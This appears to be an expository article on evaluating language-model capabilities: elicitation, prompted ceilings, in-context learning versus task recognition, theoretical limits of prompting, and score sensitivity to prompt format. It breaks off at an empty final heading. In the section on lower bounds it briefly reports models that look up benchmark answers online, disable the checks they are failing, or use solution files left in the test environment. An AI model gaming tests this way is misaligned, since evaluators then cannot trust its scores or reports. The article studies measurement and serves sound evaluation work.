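# Measuring in-context adaptation and prompting effort in language model capability evaluation

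## What does it mean to measure the capability of a fixed model?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solving school mathematics problems or finding security flaws in software. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use these tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations thinking of adopting it use them to judge whether it can automate a particular task. Many of the tests now examine large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A post-training evaluation of a fixed model tests the model after training without changing its weights, either before or after the developer releases it.

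A model with fixed weights can fail a test under one set of instructions and pass it under another, so it has no single score. Elicitation is the work done after training to draw out a model's capabilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task up, giving it access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other's work. An evaluator who skips elicitation may get a score well below what the model's users will achieve with it.

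### One problem under several setups

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a school word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now?

The model receives the question as a string of tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word or part of a long one. It writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. In the simplest setup, the prompt contains only the question.

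An evaluator can put solved examples before the question. In the illustration, the example is about tennis balls, and its solution says only "The answer is 11." The model copies that pattern and wrongly answers that the cafeteria has 27 apples. If the evaluator rewrites the example to show that 5 balls plus two cans of 3 makes 5 + 6 = 11, the model also writes out its working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the problem right. The 3 it has written is part of its input when it computes the second sum. In-context learning is the general term for improvement that comes from examples, instructions or feedback in the input, with the weights unchanged.

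A tool is a piece of outside software that does part of the job. Models in 2022 often made arithmetic mistakes, so Wei and colleagues also ran the equations in the model's working through a Python program and carried the correct results forward. The code that finds the equations, runs the program and passes on the results is a very small harness. A harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory. A few lines of code are enough for the apple problem, but a harness for repairing a fault in a large program may call the model hundreds of times in a loop, feed back error messages, and cut old text when the model's input is full. One complete attempt of this kind is called a trajectory. The AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing such an agent tests the model and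 the harness working together.

These differences are large on real tests. On GSM8K, a collection of word problems like the one about apples, Google's PaLM 540B scored 17.9% with answer-only examples, 56.9% with worked examples and 58.6% with the calculator added, all with the same weights.

### How a prompt came to matter so much

Until 2020, the usual way to make a language model good at a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further, typically on thousands of examples of that task, and so changing its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 without fine-tuning. The model was given an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction and one example (one-shot), or as many examples as its input would hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0%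 one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult. The gaps between the three conditions tended to be wider for larger models, so zero-shot testing understated the capability of large models the most.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gives the model worked examples, followed in 2022. With eight examples, PaLM passed the previous best GSM8K result of 55%, which had required fine-tuning, and a version of GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra text alone explained the gains. In LaMDA, an older Google model, worked examples raised the GSM8K score from 6.5% to 14.3%, but having the model write a row of dots before the answer gave 6.4%, and having it write the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. Models much smaller than these gained nothing or got worse. Kojima and colleagues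 soon found that the examples were unnecessary, according to a later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer was enough to start the reasoning. A large model that had been tested only with plain questions might therefore have scored higher with one added sentence.

### Capability relative to a setup

PaLM's ability at school mathematics therefore has no single value until someone specifies the setup. We can write s(m, e) for the expected score of model m under elicitation e, where e covers everything the evaluator chooses: the prompt, the examples, the tools, the harness and the amount of text the model may use. "Expected" means averaged over the random choice of tasks and the variation in the model's output from run to run. The three PaLM percentages estimate s(m, e) for one m and three values of e.

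The prompted ceiling at budget B is the best of these expected scores among all the setups that the budget allows:

C(m, B) = max s(m, e), over all e with cost(e) ≤ B

The budget B needs a unit, such as tokens per task, money, engineer hours, or some mixture. Raising B cannot lower the ceiling, because every setup that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. How steeply scores rise with the token allowance has to be measured. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. An evaluator who had stopped at answer-only examples would have left a gap of at least 58.6 − 17.9 = 40.7 points on GSM8K.

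The tasks in this definition must be drawn fresh from a large population. If s were the score on one fixed list of a hundred questions, the best prompt would be the answer key, and every model able to copy text would have a ceiling near 100%.

Instead of taking the maximum score, *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by the average score over a distribution of prompts, which must stay above a baseline and be robust to small changes of wording. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Suppose one odd prompt in a thousand makes a model solve a task every time and the rest never do. The average is 0.1% and the maximum is 100%. The average is more useful to a company choosing a customer-service model, but it is misleading for someone worried about misuse, because a person who finds the odd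 prompt can keep using it and share it.

### Why an honest score is a lower bound

Nobody can try every setup, so the ceiling can't be observed directly, but a properly run test gives a lower bound on it. An evaluator tries setups on a development set of tasks, chooses a setup ê within the budget B, and runs it on a separate test set.

1. The test tasks played no part in choosing ê, so the average test score has expectation s(m, ê).
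2. The setup ê is one of those over which the ceiling takes its maximum, so s(m, ê) ≤ C(m, B).
3. The expected test score is therefore at most C(m, B).

Poor elicitation makes the lower bound looser but doesn't make it false. However, the bound holds only in expectation. With a true score of 60% and 50 test tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 points, so the model could easily score 67% by chance. A careful evaluator would therefore report the lower end of a confidence interval, which for an observed 60% on 50 tasks is about 49% at the one-sided 95% level.

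The first step of the argument fails if the model's training data included the test questions and their solutions, because the model can then recite the solutions, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends looking for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution, before discarding a high score.

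Cheating has the same effect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of models that search online for the benchmark's answers, disable the checks they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI institutes.

The evaluator can also invalidate the argument by using the test tasks to choose the setup. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so reporting the chosen setup's score on those same tasks overstates its performance. The guide describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

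Even when all these conditions hold, the result gives little indication of how much better the model could perform. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test of finding and exploiting a common type of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new harness from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. They conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method can show an evaluator that the elicitation was optimal. That seems right for unlimited effort. An upper bound is more feasible for a small, stated budget, since an evaluator can at least search a good part of what the budget allows.

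Some evaluators now qualify their scores to reflect how they ran the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one harness and a deliberately simple procedure, and presents its scores as a conservative lower bound. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on general-assistant tasks under three harnesses. After excluding runs spoiled by a software defect, Starace found that the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. Starace calls scores from a single harness "scaffold-conditional estimates".

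### Default, ordinary and determined use

Much confusion about scores comes from running together three questions that need different setups.

To measure what a model does by default, the evaluator uses the developer's standard settings, states the task plainly, and leaves the safeguards on. This is a reasonable way to check whether an update has broken something.

When the question is what an ordinary user gets, the test should resemble real use, with the product's own harness and prompts like those customers write. The natural summary is an average over those prompts. Elicitation still applies, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines it as reaching the level relevant to the question, which need not be the model's upper limit.

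The most a determined and well-resourced user could get from a model is its prompted ceiling at that user's budget. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state. Skill at elicitation may also be getting easier to obtain. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models built harnesses for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and all 72 runs beat its score without a harness, by 0.275 on average.

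The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more than one of these. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, summarises the code as saying that elicitation must match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

A toy example shows why the choice matters. Suppose 60% of the problems in a population take one step and 40% take several. When answering directly, model A solves 90% of the one-step problems and 20% of the multi-step problems, for a total of 54 + 8 = 62%. Model B solves 80% and 10%, for a total of 48 + 4 = 52%. When the models are asked to show their working, neither model's score on one-step problems changes, but on multi-step problems A's score rises to 40% and B's to 80%. Suppose also that ordinary users ask for working a quarter of the time.

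| Who is asking | Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default test | Direct answers | 62% | 52% |
| Ordinary users | Working on a quarter of questions | 64% | 59% |
| Determined user | Working on every question | 70% | 80% |

Model A is better for most customers, but model B is more worrying. A default test would have wrongly ranked A as the more worrying model because it doesn't measure the elicitation gap, which is 8 points for A and 28 for B.

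The ranking of real models can also change with the prompt. On CSQA, a test of common sense, Wei and colleagues found GPT-3 slightly ahead of PaLM with answer-only examples, 79.5% to 78.1%. With worked examples, PaLM led by 79.9% to 73.5%, because its score rose slightly while GPT-3's fell by six points. When each model is scored on the better of its two setups, they are nearly level. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore make a comparison unfair, by favouring whichever model the prompt happens to suit.

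### Which techniques leave the weights alone

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways of improving a model after its initial training. Some of these methods change the model's weights and others do not, and their names can be misleading about which do.

| Technique | Weights of the tested model |
|---|---|
| Instructions, examples or worked steps in the prompt | Fixed |
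| Tools that the prompt explains and the harness runs | Fixed |
| Harnesses that loop, plan or split up a task | Fixed |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | Fixed |
| A separately trained verifier that picks the best answer | Fixed (only the verifier's weights change) |
| Fine-tuning, including fine-tuning to use a tool | Changed |
| Training at test time: brief extra training on the task in hand | Changed |

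Fine-tuning produces a different model, m′, and s(m′, e) can exceed C(m, B). The prompted ceiling therefore does not limit someone who has the weights and can train them further. Davidson and colleagues put typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the original training cost. METR includes basic fine-tuning in its elicitation guidelines partly because a thief, a lab employee or anyone who downloads an openly released model could do it. The prompted ceiling is the relevant quantity when users can reach a model only through its developer's interface and have no option to fine-tune it.

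## Does material in the prompt reveal a capability or teach a new one?

A model might score 10% on translation from an obscure language, then 60% once the evaluator adds a dictionary and fifty sample translations to the prompt. The model may have already known the language and used the samples only to work out what the evaluator wanted, which is called task recognition. Or it may have learned words and rules from the prompt that weren't in its training data, which is called task learning. Both are forms of in-context learning, and they can produce identical scores.

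Whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught one affects how much of the gain to credit to the model. Any user who finds a suitable hint can elicit an ability already in the weights, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the user must have it or a document that contains it. Both kinds of gain count towards the prompted ceiling as long as the budget covers the material. An evaluator should still record what the prompt contained and who could have obtained it, because more people could misuse a model that needs only a public textbook than one that needs notes only an expert could write.

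### Examples with the wrong labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models use the answers in their examples. It covered six models, the largest being GPT-3, and 26 datasets, though the two largest models were tested on only six of them. The datasets contained multiple-choice questions and classification tasks, such as labeling a film review "positive" or "negative". Each prompt held 16 examples, with either correct answers or answers drawn at random. Examples with correct answers usually produced clearly better scores than no examples. Replacing the correct answers with random ones lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

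Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Examples that did not pair inputs with labels were about as useful as none. The models had apparently used the examples to tell what kind of text to expect, which answers to choose from and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned new tasks, if learning strictly means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

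Some results were exceptions to the averages. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (weights), lost nearly 14 points when the labels were random. The design is also flawed as a test of learning, because random labels follow no rule that a model could learn. A fairer test needs a consistent but unfamiliar rule.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on 16 classification datasets. Besides correct and random labels, they used arbitrary digits as labels, reassigned for every prompt, with no instruction describing the task. A model could do well only by working out from the examples what each digit meant. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, and scores stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of examples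 increased. With digits, scores rose steeply as either increased, and given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with correct labels. It seems that small models can already recognize a familiar task and that size and examples add little to this ability, while learning a new task from the prompt takes a large model and more examples.

The models may have learned less here than it seems, because a model that already separates good reviews from bad ones only has to learn which digit stands for which. Pan and colleagues accept that mapping digits back onto familiar concepts could count as an advanced form of recognition.

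Swapped labels are harder because the model must ignore the ordinary meaning of the words, for example by calling a good review negative. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models could adopt the new meanings after enough examples, while small models kept using the ordinary ones. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave hundreds or thousands of examples to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts very long inputs. Scores rose on a wide range of tasks, and the added examples could override habits from training that persisted when the model saw only a few.

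The evidence on small models is mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from SST-2, a set of film reviews, with their labels swapped. The model, which had scored 90.4% with no examples, then gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the swapped one 52.6%. Krishna Kumar infers that examples can't redefine labels in a model this size, but the experiment stopped at eight examples, and a model halfway through learning the new rule would produce the same figures. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned swapped labels on one group of tasks, including some with little more than a billion parameters.

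Invented rules give clearer evidence of learning. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) used a made-up operation, a (?) b, whose result is a + b + 1. With no examples, the model replied that the question was unclear. As the number of examples rose to eight, its answer to 51 (?) 36 changed from 87, which is ordinary addition, to 88, which follows the new rule. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on new numerical functions with several inputs. The models' errors were close to those of Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, and far below those of a method that copies the answer from the nearest example, so copying can't fully explain the models' performance.

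The ability to learn from examples also depends on training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) found that general-purpose models struggled to benefit from many examples on standard prediction tasks. The paper's own model, which was further trained on millions of artificial tasks, became steadily more accurate as the number of examples rose from 8 to 1,024.

### The prompt as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed a theory that treats a prompt as evidence. Training text contains many recurring patterns, such as lists of capital cities or reviews with ratings. Call each pattern a concept, c. A model that reads a prompt x then predicts an answer y by averaging over the concepts:

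p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x), summed over c, where p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

Here p(c) reflects how common the concept was in training, and p(x | c) is how well the concept explains the prompt. Examples only shift weight among existing concepts, towards those that fit. *Position* (2024) illustrates this with the pairs "Gandhi was", "Indian" and "Jefferson was", "American", which share the concept of nationality. The proof assumes that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes far simpler than human writing.

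The theory can explain Min and colleagues' result. A series of film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", is strong evidence that the task is to judge sentiment, even if half the labels are wrong.

The Bayesian account also predicts the shape of the learning curve. The odds of one concept against all the alternatives after reading the prompt equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the concept explains the examples. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. After five examples the concept has a probability of 3%, so an evaluator who stopped there would see almost no effect. The probability rises to 51% after ten examples and 97% after fifteen.

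*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports S-shaped curves like this in Llama-3.1-8B. The model was given up to 128 example answers that fitted an unusual personality, then answered questions about whether it would make certain statements. Each further example added less evidence than the last, so the total evidence from N examples grew with N^(1−α), where α is a fitted constant. The paper's formula also covered direct changes to the model's internal activity, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results.

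The fit is impressive, but it covers behaviours that the model could already produce. Some evidence also suggests that real models depart from the theory. Krishna Kumar cites work by Falck and colleagues in which in-context learning broke the consistency rules that Bayesian updating obeys. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention* (2025) traces recognition and learning to different attention heads, which are small components of the network, so one process may not account for both. Niu and Dutta (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested the Pythia models at successive stages of training and concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

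### Limits on what a prompt can do

If a prompt can only select among concepts that training supplied, there should be some tasks that no prompt can make the model do. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, worked out which ones for an ideal Bayesian predictor and checked the theory on small networks. They trained the networks on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from a different coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for the chance of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

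Putting suitable flips in the prompt can prepare this predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. One head in eight flips gives a predicted probability of heads of 2/10. Nineteen heads in 98 flips gives the same prediction, 20/100, but later flips shift it much less. In general, a long enough prompt can prepare the predictor for a single task if training gave that task some probability.

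A mixture of tasks may not meet that condition. Suppose a coin is chosen with equal probability from two, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After six heads in ten flips, someone who knew this would be 94% sure it was the second coin and would give heads a 76% chance on the next flip. The trained predictor gives 7/12, or 58%. Adding flips to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because extra heads favour one coin, extra tails favour the other, and equal numbers of both make the predictor adjust more slowly to new flips.

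The experiments matched this analysis. Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which are strings of freely chosen numbers that need not correspond to any text. A soft prompt of length six made the networks optimal for the single coin, but the best sequence of six flips did not. No kind of prompt made the networks optimal for the two-coin mixture, though retraining all the weights did.

The other problem case is a task that training never covered and that calls for behaviour unlike that of any task it did cover. Genewein and colleagues admit that such tasks are hard to identify for a leading model, because nobody knows its exact training distribution and the model can already carry out sophisticated procedures.

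Petrov and colleagues, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a similar limit by analyzing attention. A transformer, the network behind most language models, uses attention to combine information from different tokens as a weighted average. Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a new prefix then takes half the attention. The weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, but their ratio stays at 3 to 2. If a prefix with value v₀ takes a share α of the attention, the output changes from t to αv₀ + (1 − α)t. The prefix can add its own value and scale down the rest, but it can't change the relative attention among the other tokens. This argument holds strictly only for a single layer, because later layers receive altered inputs and their attention can change. Petrov and colleagues therefore conclude only that prompts can bring out existing skills but may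 be unable to teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

Some theorems seem to contradict this, but their proofs use specially chosen weights, whereas an evaluator has to take a model's weights as they are. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that prompts alone can adapt to a very broad class of functions. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a later result by Petrov and colleagues also rests on a specially built network.

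A prompt's length also limits how much information it can supply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a 100-token prompt carries at most about 1,560 bits. Specifying the answers to 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions takes 10,000 bits, which is more than the prompt can hold. For a model to answer them all correctly, its weights would have to supply a rule that generates the answers.

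*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for text prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. The paper also shows that a model that can't do a task unaided usually still can't when given a prompt much shorter than the task, and that much longer prompts tend to make a model give the same answer to different questions. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. But the theorems assume one prompt for all the questions and measure the probability of a fixed answer. They don't cover a model that writes out its working before answering, and real tasks have much more structure than arbitrary lists of answers.

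### Measuring adaptation

Since theory can't settle the matter for a particular model, evaluators need to measure it. Let A(k) be the average score with k examples in the prompt, over many test tasks and many random choices of examples. Three quantities summarise the result:

- the learning curve, which is A(k) plotted against k
- the gain, A(k) − A(0)
- the number of examples needed to reach a threshold score τ, which is the smallest k with A(k) ≥ τ

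The gain depends heavily on the starting point, A(0). A vague instruction lowers A(0) and so makes the examples look more useful than they are. A noisy curve can also cross a threshold by luck, so it is safer to require that the curve stay above the threshold at larger k.

None of these quantities separates recognition from learning, so evaluators add controls:

| What the prompt contains | What a high score suggests |
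|---|---|
| Clear instruction, no examples | The model can already do the task |
| Examples with random labels | It recognised the task or the answer format |
| Examples with arbitrary symbols as labels | It learned what the symbols stand for |
| Examples with swapped labels (scored by the new rule) | It learned a rule that conflicts with training |
| Examples of a newly invented rule | It learned the rule, or assembled it from familiar parts |
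| The question without its reference document | It knew the answer already or could guess it |

Krishna Kumar's figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much a control can change the interpretation of a gain from examples. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 40.6% with no examples to 78.4% with eight correct ones, a gain of 37.8 points. Eight examples with every label swapped still gave 71.6%, measured against the true labels, so about 31 of those points didn't depend on correct labels. The labels mattered much more on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy there rose from 60.9% to 77.6% with correct examples but fell to 58.9% with systematically wrong ones. Random labels would be a cleaner control in both cases, because systematically wrong labels remove the correct rule but can also teach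 the model a different one.

### Translating Kalamang from one book

Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) used it to test whether a model can learn a language from its prompt. The materials were a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. The paper scored translations with chrF, which measures how much their short character strings overlap with those of a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

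The best models at the time scored 44.7 translating Kalamang into English and 45.8 translating English into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose input could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

This looks like task learning in a strong sense. The model can't have recognised Kalamang vocabulary that hardly appeared in its training data, although training had already given it a command of English and a general ability to translate. It was natural to infer that the model had learned rules from the grammar and applied them.

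Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested that reading by prompting models separately with the book's explanations of grammar rules and its translated example sentences. Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar, and a conventional translation model fine-tuned on translated sentences performed comparably to a language model with the book. Grammatical information did help on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

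The models had still learned from the prompt, but their scores were no evidence that they could use a written description of a language to translate. An evaluator would need to test them without the example sentences before claiming that they could.

### Learning from documents and from experience

Newer benchmarks test learning from documents more broadly. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts containing material that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered historical events and new product manuals. One context is the manual for an invented drone delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command, but it failed the task because its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required.

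In the results from February 2026, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures shouldn't be taken as current. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, the solving rate fell below 1%, which is good evidence that the successes relied on the prompt.

A model could learn most of what a document contains and still score poorly, because a solution had to satisfy every item on a checklist, with 16.6 items on average. A model that met each item 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 0.92^16.6 ≈ 25% of the tasks. Format errors also appeared in 35% of GPT-5.1's failed solutions.

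Models scored lowest, at about 12%, on tasks where they had to infer laws from data or work within a simulated environment. They did better at applying rules that the document stated. This is roughly the reverse of the Kalamang result, where examples helped and stated rules did not, so it seems unwise to generalise from either about which kind of material models learn from best. *CLBench-V* (2026), which adds images, separates three levels of task to help locate failures more precisely: finding evidence in the context, applying new information from it, and learning new knowledge from it.

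*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing context-handling methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt. Missing information was rarely the problem, since the paper traced 95.5% of the checklist items to something in the task or context.

Other methods let the model write some of its own material. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt tasks, reflect on what had worked, and add short pieces of advice to notes that it could read on later tasks. They reported average gains over strong baselines of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks, with the weights unchanged. Interactive games with unstated rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, also require a model to gather its own evidence.

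With notes of this kind, the score on the fiftieth task depends on the previous forty-nine, so the natural learning curve plots the score against the number of tasks already attempted. If the notes are still being updated during the test, they may come to include test answers. An evaluator can freeze the notes before the test begins or report that the score includes learning during the test.

### A hundred parameters

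The line between revealing and teaching also matters for fine-tuning, where researchers can limit how much of the model changes. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Donoway and colleagues measured the gap between a model's scores before and after full fine-tuning, then trained only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

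If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about the same as a 100-token prompt. That seems too little to contain a skill such as solving mathematics problems, so most of what the improved model needed must already have been in its other weights. The parameters were chosen at random rather than for their importance, which strengthens this argument.

Donoway and colleagues have since developed a measure for cases that are less clear. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the useful information that a model absorbs from n training examples:

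EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss in bits on example i just before training on it, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. L is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no examples, the model starts by guessing (1 bit each), and its final loss is 0.1 bits. If the loss drops to 0.1 after two examples, EDL is (2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1) − 10 = 1.8 bits, which suggests the model already had the ability. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 examples, it averages 0.55 bits and EDL is 55 − 10 = 45 bits, which suggests the training taught the ability. With random labels, the loss stays at 1 bit throughout and EDL is 100 − 100 = 0.

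A single example can still make a large difference. If a model already has m candidate rules, an example that rules out all but one of them removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the task. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models and found that bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The same sum would work for a fixed model if the evaluator added each example to the prompt instead of training on it.

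By this standard, training 100 parameters mostly reveals a capability. But part of the recovered gap may come from learning the required answer format. Donoway and colleagues warn that this can look like a burst of learning early in training, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can suggest that a prompted score is too low, but it can't measure the highest score prompting could reach.

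## How far do wording and format alone move a score?

The prompts compared so far differed in the information they gave the model, for instance whether the examples had correct labels. Two prompts can also contain the same information and differ only in punctuation, phrasing or the order of the answer options. Language models often do better on one such prompt than the other, even though a careful person would do about equally well on both. A score from a single prompt therefore partly reflects how the evaluator happened to write it.

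*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short requests with versions rewritten using a checklist, and the average quality of the answers rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. But one of the short requests was only "Plan a vacation in Europe", and the rewritten version added details such as a budget and food preferences. Because the rewriting added information, the increase does not measure the effect of wording alone.

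### Separators, capitals and spaces

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of format. The study varied the mark after a field name such as "Passage" or "Answer", the spacing between fields, the capitalization, and the numbering style of the options, while keeping the examples and their order the same. The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2.

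For each task, they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setup, and the largest spread was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions).

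Some spread would appear even if all ten formats were equally good. Suppose that, for any two formats, the model gets 20% of 1,000 questions right under exactly one of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.2/1,000), or 1.4 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten such formats would average about 3 points. Chance could therefore explain a good part of a typical spread, but only a small fraction of a 76-point spread.

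Format also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the trailing model led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Formats that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another.

Testing every format on every question is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues built a search tool, FormatSpread. It uses half its testing budget to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. At each step, it draws a plausible accuracy for each format based on the results so far, then tests the format with the highest draw (or the lowest, when looking for the worst) on another batch of questions, so little of the budget goes to unpromising formats. With GPT-3.5 and 320 formats, the search cost under $10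 per task on average and found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst formats, with a maximum of 56.

### Paraphrases and the order of options

After Sclar and colleagues had measured the effect of format, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of paraphrase in *State of What Art?* They tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks, using many differently worded instructions for each task and 6.5 million test instances in all. Rewording the instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

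Deciding whether two instructions mean the same thing takes judgement. For *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025), Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues wrote ten phrasings of each of 14 prompting techniques, and pairs of researchers checked whether each phrasing kept the intended meaning. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the score changes that studies attribute to paraphrasing may therefore come from small differences in meaning.

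Reordering the answer options doesn't raise this doubt, because it leaves the question unchanged. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks option A whenever it is unsure. If the correct options are spread evenly over the four positions, the model gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right by luck and scores 70%. If every correct option is at A, it scores 100%, and if none is, it scores 60%. An evaluator can remove this effect by running each question under several orders and averaging the scores.

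### Are newer models less sensitive?

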